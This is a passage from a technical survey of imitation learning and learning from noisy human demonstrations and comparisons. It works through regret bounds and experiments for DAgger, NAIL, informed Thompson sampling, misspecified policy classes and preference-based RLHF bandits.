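DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on u. On a 100-step drive with an error rate of 1%, the cloning bound is 100, the largest possible cost. If the teacher can recover from any single error in three steps, the DAgger bound is 3 plus a constant. But if one error can lead to a state from which the teacher can't recover, u may be as large as 100, and the DAgger bound is no better than the cloning bound.

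The bound also doesn't account for the benefit of ignoring the teacher's noise. If she errs 27% of the time, a policy that always takes her usual action still disagrees with her 27% of the time. The theorem treats this disagreement as a possible loss, although the policy may do better than she does.

### Learning which answers are correct

The log|Π| guarantee for cloning requires the policy class Π to contain the teacher's policy, which can be a strong assumption. A maths problem may have millions of acceptable written solutions, and predicting which one a particular person will write is harder than recognizing a correct one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, assume instead that the agent has a finite class R of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Each candidate gives every answer to every question a score between 0 and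 1. In each of T rounds, the agent receives a question, answers it, and then sees the teacher's answer, but it never learns how good its own answer was.

Picking the most probable policy can fail badly here, even if the teacher is always right. One of Joshi and colleagues' constructions has a single question and two candidate policies. Under the first, 100 answers are correct, and under the second, 101 are, with only one answer in common. The second candidate is the true one, and the teacher always gives the shared answer. If the agent assumes that the teacher picks uniformly among the correct answers, each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the first candidate and 1/101 under the second. The agent therefore chooses the first and answers correctly 1% of the time. More demonstrations only strengthen its preference for the first candidate.

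Joshi and colleagues' algorithm gives every candidate an initial weight of 1 and picks the answer with the highest weighted score. Suppose first that scores are 0 or 1 and the teacher is always correct. After seeing the teacher's answer, the agent sets a candidate's weight to zero if the candidate scores that answer 0. It doubles the weight if the candidate scores the teacher's answer 1 and the agent's answer 0, and otherwise leaves the weight unchanged.

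The agent doubles weights without knowing whether its own answer was wrong, but the total weight never grows. The doubled candidates support the teacher's answer and not the agent's. Since the agent picked the answer with the most support, before doubling they weigh no more than the candidates that support only the agent's answer, which all drop to zero. The true reward function's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles with each real mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidates, the agent makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Without the doubling, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to |R|.

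If the teacher may be wrong, the agent cannot discard a candidate because of one demonstration. The softened update changes each weight by a smaller factor:

new weight = old weight × (1 + γ)^(agent's shortfall) × (1 − γ)^(teacher's shortfall).

A shortfall is the score of the best possible answer minus the score of the answer given, both according to that candidate. The step size γ sets how strongly the agent reacts. The total weight still never grows. Write Reg for the agent's total shortfall under the true reward function and D for the teacher's. After T rounds the true function has weight (1 + γ)^Reg × (1 − γ)^D, which again is at most |R|. Taking logarithms leads to Joshi and colleagues' Theorem 5:

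Reg ≤ (1 + 2γ)D + log₂|R|/γ.

They state this for every γ between 0 and 1. One inequality in their proof fails when γ exceeds about 0.75, but the useful values are much smaller.

The comparator on the left is the best possible answer to every question, so Reg is regret against the optimum. However, the right-hand side contains the teacher's own regret against the same optimum, D, with a coefficient above one. Subtracting D from both sides gives the regret against the teacher:

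Reg − D ≤ 2γD + log₂|R|/γ.

The best step size is √(log₂|R|/(2D)), which makes the right-hand side 2√(2D·log₂|R|). Since D cannot exceed T, this is of order √(T log|R|). This square-root rate applies only to regret against the teacher, and the agent's regret against the optimum may also include all of D.

Suppose there are a million candidates and the teacher answers 10% of questions wrongly. Over 10,000 questions, D is 1,000 and the agent loses at most about 400 more than the teacher, so the bound against the optimum is about 1,400. Over a million questions, D is 100,000 and the extra loss is at most about 4,000. The bound on the agent's extra loss per question falls from 4% to 0.4%, but the bound against the optimum still includes the teacher's 10% error rate.

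The theorem assumes nothing about why the teacher errs, so it covers behavioural noise, limited exploration and even deliberate sabotage. But this generality prevents the agent from removing noise. Suppose the rushed doctor prescribes A to 73% of patients and B to 27%, and that one candidate accepts only A while another accepts only B. The guarantee against the teacher holds for every candidate at once. The agent must therefore prescribe A at least 73% of the time to match her if A is correct, and B at least 27% of the time to match her if B is correct, apart from an error that vanishes as T grows. It can do both only by reproducing her frequencies. An agent that always prescribed A would do better than the doctor if her B prescriptions were slips, but much worse if they were her only correct ones.

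A direct implementation can also be impractical because it stores a weight for every candidate. If the candidates are all the possible settings of a neural network, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Removing noise from long tasks

To do better than a noisy teacher, the agent needs an assumption about the noise. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, the teacher follows a clean policy π* with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a corruption distribution ν. The guarantee compares the agent with π*, which is better than the noisy teacher the agent observes.

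In a bandit, an agent can easily remove such noise by watching for longer. In a long task, a slip also changes every state that follows. If someone makes an arithmetic error in the third line of a calculation, an observer learns little about the correct solution from the later lines. When the teacher slips with probability η = 0.1 at each of 100 steps, only about one demonstration in 38,000 contains no slip.

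*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves that this damage is unavoidable for an agent that learns only from stored demonstrations. Even if the clean policy is deterministic and the agent knows η and ν, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in the worst case as (1 − η)^−(H+2). For η = 0.1, this factor is 3.5 for a ten-step task and about 46,000 for a hundred-step task.

Querying the teacher on the agent's own trajectories avoids the exponential growth. The teacher says what she would do in each state, but the agent's action determines the next state, so a slip by the teacher affects only that answer and not the states that follow. If the clean policy is deterministic, a bound on the agent's distance from the noisy answers can be converted into a bound on its distance from the clean policy by multiplying by a factor of order 1/(1 − η)². This expression is about 1.2 at η = 0.1 and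 does not depend on H.

The paper's main algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every policy in Π. In each round it performs the task with a weighted mixture of the policies and collects the teacher's noisy answers. It then raises the weights of policies that would make those answers likely once noise is added to them. After n rounds, the expected distance between the agent's trajectories and the clean teacher's is at most of order

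H/(1 − η) × √(log|Π|/n).

The distance is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the clean policy is deterministic, the regret per task is at most on the order of this distance times the largest total reward. On the order of H²·log|Π|/(d²(1 − η)²) rounds are enough to bring the distance down to d. The paper's lower bound grows only linearly with H, so it is unclear whether the extra factor of H is necessary.

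These results assume that the agent knows η and ν, which it rarely does. A second algorithm works without this knowledge if the clean policy is deterministic, η is at most α, ν never gives any single action a probability above ρ, and α(1 + ρ) < 1. The last condition guarantees that the correct action is the teacher's most frequent one, because she takes it with probability at least 1 − η and any particular wrong action with probability at most ηρ. The distance is then at most of order log|Π|/((1 − α(1 + ρ))²n), a bound that does not depend on H.

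The paper tests these ideas on language models, where the teacher is a larger or better-trained model rather than a person. The usual method is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns from the teacher's predictions for each next token, or piece of text. The NAIL versions in the experiments use gradient training instead of weights over policies, and their student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling tokens at random, as in ordinary distillation.

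In the first experiment, a small model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down each running sum. In the noisy condition, each of the teacher's sums had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and all sums after the first wrong one were random. Only about three in a thousand stored solutions would have every sum correct. Behaviour cloning and ordinary distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions, while both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy. Without noise, cloning learned fastest. The noise was deliberately more severe than real slips, which often leave some useful information in the later steps.

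The second experiment used school-level word problems. The teacher was a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student had 270 million parameters. The teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems at its normal level of randomness and none with the randomness turned up. The student solved 9.09% before training. With the normal teacher, the best interactive methods raised this to about 40%, well above cloning. With the noisy teacher, cloning and ordinary distillation reduced the student's accuracy to zero, but NAIL still improved it. According to the paper's main text, only one version of NAIL learned from the noisy teacher, but according to the appendix, both did.

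### Why a consistent mistake survives

All of these gains come from errors that vary from one answer to the next. The doctor who gave up on treatment A after one failure prescribes B every time the agent asks. DAgger can copy her perfectly, so ε_N is zero and the agent's cost equals hers. In Theorem 5, her shortfall D grows by the same amount with every patient.

The noise model does no better. Her behaviour is consistent with a clean policy of prescribing B without noise, but also with a clean policy of prescribing A that is corrupted towards B nearly every time. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* acknowledges that the clean policy may be impossible to identify when the corruption is unknown. Its condition α(1 + ρ) < 1 rules out the second explanation. So the assumption that lets the agent ignore the rushed doctor's slips also makes it copy the inexperienced doctor's mistake. As the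 two clinics showed, no algorithm that sees only prescriptions can do well in both cases.

An assumption that links different states can sometimes help. Suppose a doctor sees ten equally common types of patient, and prescribes A to nine of them and B to the tenth, which she has little experience treating. If the agent assumes that the same treatment is best for all ten, it can regard B as a mistake and prescribe A to everyone. This works when the assumption is true because her mistake, though consistent within one type, is rare across types. But if the tenth type really does need B, the agent discards something she has learned.

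### When the agent cannot copy the teacher

If an agent considers only "A for everyone" and "B for everyone", its policy class does not include the doctor's actual policy. Usually this is not by choice. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a humanoid robot whose body differs from its teacher's and a self-driving car that perceives the road differently from a human driver. They call the resulting loss misspecification error. More data, more computation or a better algorithm cannot remove it.

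In DAgger's bound, this error is part of ε_N. If the best policy in the agent's class still disagrees with the teacher in 2% of states, the bound includes a permanent term of 0.02 × uH. The log|Π|/n guarantee for cloning no longer applies, because it assumes the class contains the teacher's policy.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that demonstrations still contain enough information for a reasonable guarantee. Their tournament algorithm, STILE, has regret against the teacher of at most three times the product of the horizon and the distance between the teacher and the nearest policy in the class, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grows. The distance adds up the differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. With a horizon of 100 steps and a distance of 0.05, the part of the bound that more data doesn't reduce is 15 out of a possible 100. But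 the tournament compares every pair of policies in the class. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs, and neural networks define much larger classes.

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can always avoid this kind of search. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues (2024) for tasks with H steps and two actions per step. For any class size up to 2ᴴ, there are tasks in which coming within 1/4 of optimal takes a number of queries or simulated steps proportional to the class size. This holds even if the teacher, when asked about an action, reports its long-run value under her own policy. For a 30-step task, that can mean about a billion queries or simulated steps.

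Their practical algorithm therefore needs a condition on the agent's class. It alternates between finding a reward function that best separates the teacher's behaviour from the agent's and improving the agent's policy under that function, starting from states the teacher visited. Let ε_Π be the largest improvement that the class can miss, compared with taking the best action in each of those states. With unlimited demonstrations, the regret against the teacher after n repetitions is at most

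Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R|/n),

where ε is now the error in each policy improvement and R is again the class of reward functions. If ε_Π stays constant as tasks get longer, the cost of misspecification grows linearly with H. If the class is so poor that ε_Π grows with H too, this cost is quadratic again.

The approach of Joshi and colleagues avoids this problem when the only difficulty is predicting the teacher, because their theorem makes no assumption about her policy. It still requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and it assumes the agent can give any possible answer, which a robot with fewer joints than its teacher cannot do.

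## How much do stored demonstrations save an agent that also sees rewards?

An agent that sees its own rewards can discover that the inexperienced doctor was wrong about treatment A. How much her demonstrations reduce its regret, compared with learning alone, depends on how it interprets them. A demonstration contains a choice and often its outcome, but the agent can learn from the choice only if it has a model of how the teacher chooses.

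### Choices as evidence about rewards

Informed Thompson sampling, the algorithm of Hao and colleagues, starts with a prior over the arms' true means μ. It updates this prior on N stored demonstrations and then runs ordinary Thompson sampling for T rounds. Each demonstration consists of the arm aₙ that the teacher picked and the reward rₙ that followed. By Bayes' rule,

P(μ | demonstrations) ∝ P₀(μ) × ∏ₙ P(rₙ | aₙ, μ) × P(a₁, …, a_N | μ).

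P₀ is the prior, and the middle factor is the ordinary evidence from rewards. The last factor is the evidence from the teacher's choices. For the teacher with knowledgeability λ and deliberateness β, it averages over the means m that she might perceive:

P(a₁, …, a_N | μ) = ∫ P(m | μ) ∏ₙ p(aₙ | m) dm,

where p(aₙ | m) is the Boltzmann probability and P(m | μ) is a Gaussian distribution around the true means with standard deviation 1/λ. A partially informed agent omits the last factor. This amounts to assuming β = 0, so that the teacher picked at random and only her rewards are informative.

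Suppose the agent knows that one of two treatments, A and B, has a mean reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. It starts out 50% confident in each. A teacher who knows the means and has β = 10 gives ten demonstrations, seven of A and three of B. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e, and each choice of B divides them by e. The odds become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the agent is 98% confident in A. The ten rewards alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would add only 0.2 to the log odds on average, which would take the agent from 50% to about 55%.

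The result is different if the teacher has no noise but a λ of 10, and demonstrates A ten times. She prefers the better arm with probability 0.76, so the first demonstration raises the odds to about 3.2 to 1. The other nine add nothing, because they follow from the same perceived means. An agent that treated all ten as independent would compute odds of about 100,000 to 1. Hao and colleagues write the choice factor as a product of separate probabilities P(aₙ | μ), which is exact only if the teacher's knowledge is perfect. However, their practical algorithm avoids this mistake by fitting a single set of perceived means to all the demonstrations.

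### A regret bound that depends on the demonstrations

The usual analysis of Thompson sampling, by Russo and Van Roy (2016), cannot show how much demonstrations help. It relies on the fact that Thompson sampling picks each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is best, given the data so far. Write a* for the best arm. The expected regret in round t is then

Σₐ Pₜ(a* = a) × (Eₜ[μ(a) | a* = a] − Eₜ[μ(a)]).

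The bracket is the amount by which the agent would raise its estimate of arm a's reward if it learned that a was the best arm. When this amount is large, the arm's reward is informative about which arm is best. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares, so the squared regret of a round is at most K times the information gained in it. The total information the agent can gain about a* is at most its initial uncertainty, the entropy of a*, which is at most log K. These two bounds give a Bayesian regret of at most √(T·K·log K) over T rounds.

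A good prior lowers the entropy in this bound, but the factor K stays. Hao and colleagues remove it by applying the Cauchy–Schwarz step to a smaller set U, the arms the teacher demonstrated at least once. They bound the regret from the remaining arms separately, by the probability that U misses the best arm multiplied by the largest regret this could cause. Only the proof uses U, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it.

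For K independent arms with means drawn from a standard Gaussian prior and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, their theorem bounds the Bayesian regret by

2√(2 log K)·T·f₁ + 4√(2 log K) + √(T·f₂·(log f₂ + f₁·log(K/f₁))).

Here f₁ bounds the probability that the teacher never demonstrated the best arm, and f₂ bounds the expected number of different arms she demonstrated. The factor 2√(2 log K) bounds the expected difference between the best and worst means. In full,

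f₁ = 3/T + (1 − 1/[α₂(1 + α₁ + log T/log(1/α₁) + K/(Tβ))])^N,

f₂ = min{1 + α₁ + α₂·KN/(Tβ) + 1/T, K},

with α₁ = K·min{log(Tβ)/β, 1} and α₂ = exp(β√(2 log(TK))/λ).

The first of these, α₁, reflects the teacher's noise. It bounds the expected number of other arms so close to the best that the teacher may easily pick them by accident, and it goes to zero as β grows. The second, α₂, reflects the teacher's limited exploration. It is 1 for a teacher with perfect knowledge and grows exponentially as λ falls.

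Suppose a teacher with perfect knowledge and β = 1,000 gives demonstrations to an agent that faces ten arms and a thousand rounds. The two best arms typically differ by about 0.5, so the teacher almost always chooses the best one. After 40 demonstrations, the regret bound is about 35, compared with 152 without demonstrations. After only ten, the bound is over 400 and therefore useless, even though a single demonstration from this teacher would almost certainly reveal the best arm.

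The formula also requires K to be at least log₂T, and f₁ makes sense only if α₁ is below 1. With five arms and a thousand rounds, the first condition fails, and the second would require a β of about 55. One step in the proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. A standard Gaussian tail argument fixes the error by replacing log K in the first term with log(2K/f₁), which raises the bound in the example from 35 to about 48.

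### What the simulations found

The exact update has no closed form because the Boltzmann probabilities are not conjugate to a Gaussian prior. Hao and colleagues approximate a draw from the posterior by fitting randomly perturbed data. In each round the agent adds fresh noise to every reward it has seen, gives each demonstrated choice a random weight, and draws a random centre for the prior. It then finds the true means μ and perceived means m that minimize the sum of three penalties, for errors in predicting the rewards, for errors in predicting the teacher's choices, and for departing from the prior. The last penalty includes λ² times the squared distance between μ and m. If λ is small, m can change to fit the teacher's choices with little effect on μ, so the agent largely ignores her preferences.

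Hao and colleagues compared this agent with a partially informed one and with an uninformed one that ignored the demonstrations. They used two environments, a bandit with five independent arms and a linear bandit with 20 arms, each described by five numbers. In a linear bandit, an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its numbers. All arms share the same unknown weights, so the agent also learns about other arms when it tries one. In both environments, the teacher gave ten demonstrations, and they averaged the regret over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds.

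The first experiments varied β while keeping the teacher's knowledge fixed, at perfect in one comparison and at λ = 10 in another. The informed agent's regret fell substantially as β rose. The partially informed agent did only slightly better than the uninformed one, and its regret hardly depended on β. This is expected, because ten extra rewards replace about ten rounds of exploration regardless of who chose the arms. With β fixed at 5, the informed agent's reduction in regret shrank as λ fell.

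These results support the idea behind the theorem but do not test its formula. The five-armed bandit violates both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem does not cover linear bandits with dependent arms.

### From bandits to longer tasks

Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to a Markov decision process that runs forever without restarts. The agent is judged by its average reward per step, and its regret after T steps is T times the best possible average minus the total reward it collected. They assume the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. In their theory, the agent knows the rewards but has to learn the transitions.

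The algorithm, informed posterior sampling, first updates its prior using the demonstrated transitions and the teacher's choices, then runs ordinary posterior sampling. The environment never restarts, so an episode here is just a period between policy changes. The theory covers only a teacher with perfect knowledge and requires the agent to know β.

The bound depends on the demonstrations through one number, ε, which is the probability that the first policy the agent draws is not the optimal one. Write v̄ for the largest amount of total reward that starting in one state rather than another can be worth. The Bayesian regret is at most

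3v̄ + 2v̄(R₁ + R₂ + R₃),

where R₁ is ε times the number of episodes, R₂ is of order S√(εAT) up to logarithms, and R₃ is at most εT. If the demonstrations settle which policy is optimal, all three vanish and the regret stays below 3v̄ however long the agent runs.

The proof uses the fact that, averaged over what the agent might see, the probability of drawing a wrong policy never rises above ε. When the policy is right, differences between the agent's reward and the optimal average cancel from one step to the next, leaving a loss of at most v̄ where a run of correct episodes ends. When the policy is wrong, the loss depends on errors in the transitions the agent drew. These errors shrink as the agent visits each state more often, and they count in only a fraction ε of the steps. Combining these two effects with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the √ε in R₂.

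The best rate requires a known upper limit ε̂ on ε. If episode k lasts ε̂k steps, rounded up, the regret is at most 3v̄ plus a term of order v̄SA√(ε̂T), again ignoring logarithms. Agrawal and Jia (2017) give a bound of order v̄√(SAT) for agents without demonstrations. The new bound is lower only if ε̂ is below about 1/(SA), which is 1% in a task with 50 states and two actions.

To bound ε, Tang and colleagues consider an observer who picks the teacher's most frequent action in each state. They assume that the best action beats every other by at least a fixed amount of long-run value, and that β is large enough for the teacher to pick it at least two-thirds of the time. Then, after N demonstrated steps,

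ε ≤ 2S(1 + 1.06N)·exp(−cN).

The decline is exponential in N, but the constant c can be extremely small. In a task with six states, two actions, β = 3 and v̄ = 1, the proof gives a c below 10⁻¹⁸, so the bound is uninformative until the teacher has demonstrated far more than 10¹⁸ steps. The constant is this small because the observer needs to see every state many times, and the proof allows for a teacher who reaches some states only through a long series of mistakes. A higher β makes these mistakes rarer and so lowers c further, although it also makes each demonstration more reliable.

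In practice far fewer demonstrations were enough. Tang and colleagues tested an approximate version of the algorithm that infers β and assumes perfect knowledge. One test environment was RiverSwim, a chain of states with a small reward at the near end and a much larger one at the far end, which the agent can reach only by repeatedly swimming against a current. With 25 states, 250 demonstrated steps and a run of 100,000 steps, the agent using this algorithm had a regret of 108. An agent that treated the demonstrations as ordinary transitions had a regret of about 33,500, and one that ignored them had a regret of about 38,600.

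The next table shows average regret over 20 runs of 100,000 steps as the number of demonstrations increases. ClusterRing is a ring of ten connected clusters of states with sparse rewards, and Grid4Room is a small maze. The agents in the first row had slightly different settings from those in the other rows.

| Demonstrated steps per state–action pair | RiverSwim, 50 states | ClusterRing, 100 states | Grid4Room, 20 states |
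|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,558 | 4,975 | 6,252 |
| 1 | 42,813 | 919 | 1,029 |
| 2 | 4,484 | 619 | 621 |
| 3 | 206 | 478 | 442 |
| 5 | 248 | 325 | 202 |
| 10 | 257 | 171 | 51 |

In ClusterRing and Grid4Room, regret falls steadily with more demonstrations. In RiverSwim, the agent does worse with 100 demonstrated steps than with none, probably because such a short demonstration rarely reaches the far end of the chain. With 300 steps the problem is almost solved, and further demonstrations make no clear difference.

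The saving also depends on which algorithm the informed agent is compared with. IMED-RL, a different method that explores without demonstrations, had a regret of 72 in Grid4Room, while the informed agent with five steps per pair had 161 in the main experiment. Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. In the 50-state RiverSwim, IMED-RL had a regret of about 37,900 and the informed agent had 137.

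### Outcomes without actions

Sometimes an agent can see how well an expert does but not what the expert did, as when a hospital publishes a colleague's recovery rates without her prescriptions. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study this case for bandits. The expert always takes the best action, and the agent has a prior over a set of possible worlds θ. After N outcomes y₁, …, y_N, it updates to

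P₁(θ) ∝ P₀(θ) × ∏ₙ P(yₙ | θ, a*(θ)),

where a*(θ) is the action that would be best in world θ. The agent asks of each world how likely these outcomes would be if they came from that world's best action.

Their bound on Bayesian regret is

C√(T·[H(a*) − I(a*; D)]).

H(a*) is the entropy of the best action under the prior, D is the set of expert outcomes, and C depends on the problem. The mutual information I(a*; D) is how much D is expected to lower that entropy. Suppose eight actions are equally likely to be best, and the outcomes narrow them to two. The entropy falls from log 8 to log 2, a third of its former value, so the bound, which scales with the square root of the entropy, falls by 42%. C may still include the total number of actions, the weakness that Hao and colleagues found in the standard argument. If the Cauchy–Schwarz factor also fell from eight to two, as in their analysis,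 the bound would fall by 71%.

Expert outcomes can also be worthless. If the better treatment cures 70% of patients in every possible clinic, a record of 70% cures does not help the agent find out which treatment it is, though a single look at the prescription would. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that expert outcomes carry no information when the best action has the same outcome distribution in every possible world. In simulations with 500 such worlds and 50 actions, expert outcomes did not reduce regret. When each world had slightly different random distributions, 2,000 outcomes brought regret almost to zero from the start. However, the agent knew that the true world was on a list of 500, which makes a distinctive record much easier to recognize.

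In another setting, the agent learned alongside the expert and could update each round on either its own result or the expert's, but not both. An agent that chose the source with more expected information about the best action had 12% and 8% less regret after 2,000 rounds than agents restricted to a single source.

This update depends on trusting the expert. Suppose A cures 70% of patients in one world and 30% in another, while B cures 50% in both. In the first world, an inexperienced doctor wrongly prefers B and records 50 cures in 100 patients. An agent that believes she always picks the best treatment puts the odds that A is the worse treatment at about 6,100 to 1. Thompson sampling then tries A about once in 6,100 rounds, and its results with B cannot correct the belief because B performs equally well in both worlds. If the doctor had recorded 100 cures in 200 patients, the agent would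 try A about once in 37 million rounds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. An agent that trusts the expert comes to believe in the world whose best action would produce outcomes most like those it saw. This is the true world if the expert rarely makes mistakes, but otherwise the agent can become confident in the wrong one and suffer linear regret. The researchers propose that the agent learn the expert's policy together with the environment. The agent then no longer assumes that the expert prefers good actions, so it is safer but learns less from an expert who is good.

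### Many demonstrations from a teacher who knows little

Suppose the agent has the right model, including the correct λ, and an unlimited supply of choices without their rewards. If it also knows β, it can work out the exact gaps between the teacher's perceived means from how often she chooses each arm. But her choices depend on the true means only through what she perceives, so they cannot teach the agent anything about the environment that she does not know. In a bandit whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, perceived means with an error of 1/λ are as informative as λ² trials of each arm, so watching a teacher with λ = 1 forever is no more informative than trying each arm once.

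For two arms with standard Gaussian priors, the teacher perceives the worse arm as better with probability arctan(1/λ)/π, which is 25% for λ = 1 and about 3% for λ = 10. Before any demonstrations, the entropy of the best arm is log 2, or 0.69. Unlimited choices from a teacher with λ = 1 lower it only to 0.50, which reduces the entropy bound by 15%. With λ = 10, they lower the entropy to about 0.07 and reduce the bound by 68%.

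Some noise is useful in this limit. A teacher with λ = 1 and no noise always shows the same arm, so the agent learns which arm she prefers but not how strongly. The entropy then stays at 0.56, and the bound falls by only 10%.

This limit does not apply to the rewards in the demonstrations, because they come from the environment rather than from the teacher's beliefs. With enough of them, the agent would identify the best arm even if the teacher never did. But the teacher rarely picks the arms she underrates, so there are few rewards from the arms the agent most needs to check. If β is 5 and she perceives a gap of 1 between two arms, she picks the one she thinks is worse about once in 150 demonstrations, so a hundred rewards from it would take about 15,000.

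The bound of Hao and colleagues rises as λ falls, but it greatly exaggerates the effect. In the earlier example with ten arms and β = 1,000, lowering λ from infinity to 1,000 raises α₂ from 1 to 73, even though the teacher still has the equivalent of a million trials of each arm. It now takes about 3,300 demonstrations, instead of 40, to make f₁ equally small, and the bound is then about 90 instead of 35. After about 12,000 demonstrations, f₂ reaches K and the saving disappears from the bound. The published exponent in α₂ should also be twice as large, because the teacher can overrate one arm while underrating another, and this correction makes the result even worse.

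The bound worsens with more demonstrations even if the teacher knows everything, because U includes any arm she has picked even once by accident. An agent with the correct posterior avoids this problem because it accounts for how rarely she picked that arm. Poor knowledge does delay the benefit of demonstrations, as the formula implies, but the formula's behaviour for large N comes from the choice of U and does not measure the real limit.

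Tang and colleagues' proof of their regret bound requires only that the agent draw environments from the correct posterior, so the bound would also cover a teacher with finite λ if the agent took λ into account. The exponential decline of ε, however, depends on the teacher's perfect knowledge. With a finite λ, ε would stop falling at some level above zero unless the demonstrated transitions were enough to identify the best policy. If the teacher's limited knowledge leaves a 3% chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, ε is at least 3%. In a task with 50 states and two actions, this is above the 1% needed to improve on the bound without demonstrations, and the regret bound grows as √T again.

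Tang and colleagues also ran their algorithm with teachers whose values contained Gaussian errors, while the agent still assumed the teacher's knowledge was perfect. In the 50-state RiverSwim, a teacher with λ = 5 raised the informed agent's regret from 137 to 2,338. In Grid4Room, λ = 20 raised it from 161 to 1,713, and in ClusterRing, λ = 50 raised it from 213 to 588. In all three environments, regret was still well below that of the same kind of agent without demonstrations. Each environment had only one such teacher, with the same errors in all 20 runs, so the experiments did not measure how much the increase in regret varies between teachers with the same λ.

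## What if the person compares outcomes instead of demonstrating?

A demonstration shows only what the teacher would do. In a comparison, the agent shows her two outcomes, such as two answers from a chatbot, and she says which is better. This lets her give information about options she would never have chosen. Behavioural noise and limited exploration can still affect her answers.

### The comparison model

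The standard model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, is Boltzmann choice with two options. Other models replace the Boltzmann formula with a different link function σ, which turns a difference in value into a choice probability and equals 1/2 when the difference is zero. All of these models depend only on differences in value, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the rewards.

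In the dueling bandit, the agent picks two options in each round and pays for both. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, use the following measure of regret, where a* is the best option, μ is the true value, and aₜ and a′ₜ are the two options shown in round t:

Reg(T) = E Σₜ [σ(μ(a*) − μ(aₜ)) + σ(μ(a*) − μ(a′ₜ)) − 1].

If treatments A and B have values 0.6 and 0.5 and the teacher has β = 10, showing her both gives a regret of 0.5 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.23. Showing her A twice gives zero regret, but her answer is uninformative. This regret is measured in preference probabilities, not rewards. With β = 1, showing her A and B gives a regret of only 0.025, although the patients lose just as much, so regret figures from teachers with different β are not directly comparable.

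Comparisons can also mislead when outcomes are random. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies. One earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the other always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a teacher who compares single outcomes without error prefers it only 10% of the time. Such preferences can also be circular. Suppose X always earns 3, Y earns 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 1, and Z earns 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Then X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 64% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time.

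Noise in the teacher's comparisons can fix this problem. In Xu and colleagues' example, a Boltzmann teacher with β below about 22 prefers the better policy more than half the time, because she is nearly indifferent between 0 and 0.01 but clearly prefers 1. They rule out the problem by assuming that the probability of preferring the better policy exceeds 1/2 by at least a constant multiple of the difference in value between the two policies.

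### How many comparisons it takes to rank two options

Suppose two options differ by Δ in value, and the teacher perceives their values correctly. The probability that she prefers the better one exceeds 1/2 by some amount e, which is about βΔ/4 when βΔ is small. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of n independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most exp(−2ne²). To bring this down to 1%, the agent needs

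n = ln(100)/(2e²) ≈ 37/(βΔ)².

With Δ = 0.1 and β = 10, e is 0.23 and 44 comparisons are enough. If β falls to 1, e drops to 0.025 and the agent needs about 3,700. Halving β roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, unless the options are so far apart that the teacher rarely errs.

In longer tasks, the number of comparisons also grows with the inverse square of the target error. Xu and colleagues' algorithm for an agent with a simulator starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state it tries two actions, completes the task with the policy it has already chosen for the later steps, and asks the person which result is better. If the total reward of a task averages at most 1 and preferences grow stronger as the gap in value widens, the algorithm needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms, to find a policy within ε of the best. Their lower bound is of order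 SA/ε², so no algorithm could improve on this by more than a factor of H² and the logarithms.

As with demonstrations, repeating the comparison does not correct a poor empirical model, and a larger β only leads to a wrong majority answer after fewer repetitions.

### Starting from stored comparisons

Many developers already have a fixed set of comparisons and want to use it before the agent starts earning rewards. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) adapts informed Thompson sampling to this case. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper uses a linear bandit with K arms, each described by d numbers, and an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights θ. The teacher compares N random pairs of arms with deliberateness β. She uses her own version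 of the weights, which differs from θ by a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1/λ in each coordinate.

Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, updates its prior over θ using these comparisons. It then runs posterior sampling for T rounds and sees a numerical reward in each. Theorem 4.6 bounds its Bayesian regret by

√(T·f₂·(ln f₂ + f₁·ln(K/f₁))) + 2√(2 ln K)·T·f₁.

As in the bound of Hao and colleagues for demonstrations, the proof uses a set U of promising arms. Here U contains every arm that has won at least one comparison and every arm that never appeared in one. The quantity f₁ bounds the probability that U misses the best arm, and f₂ bounds the expected size of U. Write q for the smallest probability with which the random draw picks any given arm, and g for the smaller of 1 and ln(Tβ)/β. Then

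f₁ = 1/T + (1 − 1/[1 + exp(β(g + α₂ − α₁))])^N + (1 − q)^(2N),

f₂ = min{α₁² + (NK/(Tβ))·(1 + exp(α₁ − βα₂))^(−N) + 2/T, K},

with α₁ = Kg and α₂ = √(2 ln(2T√d))/λ.

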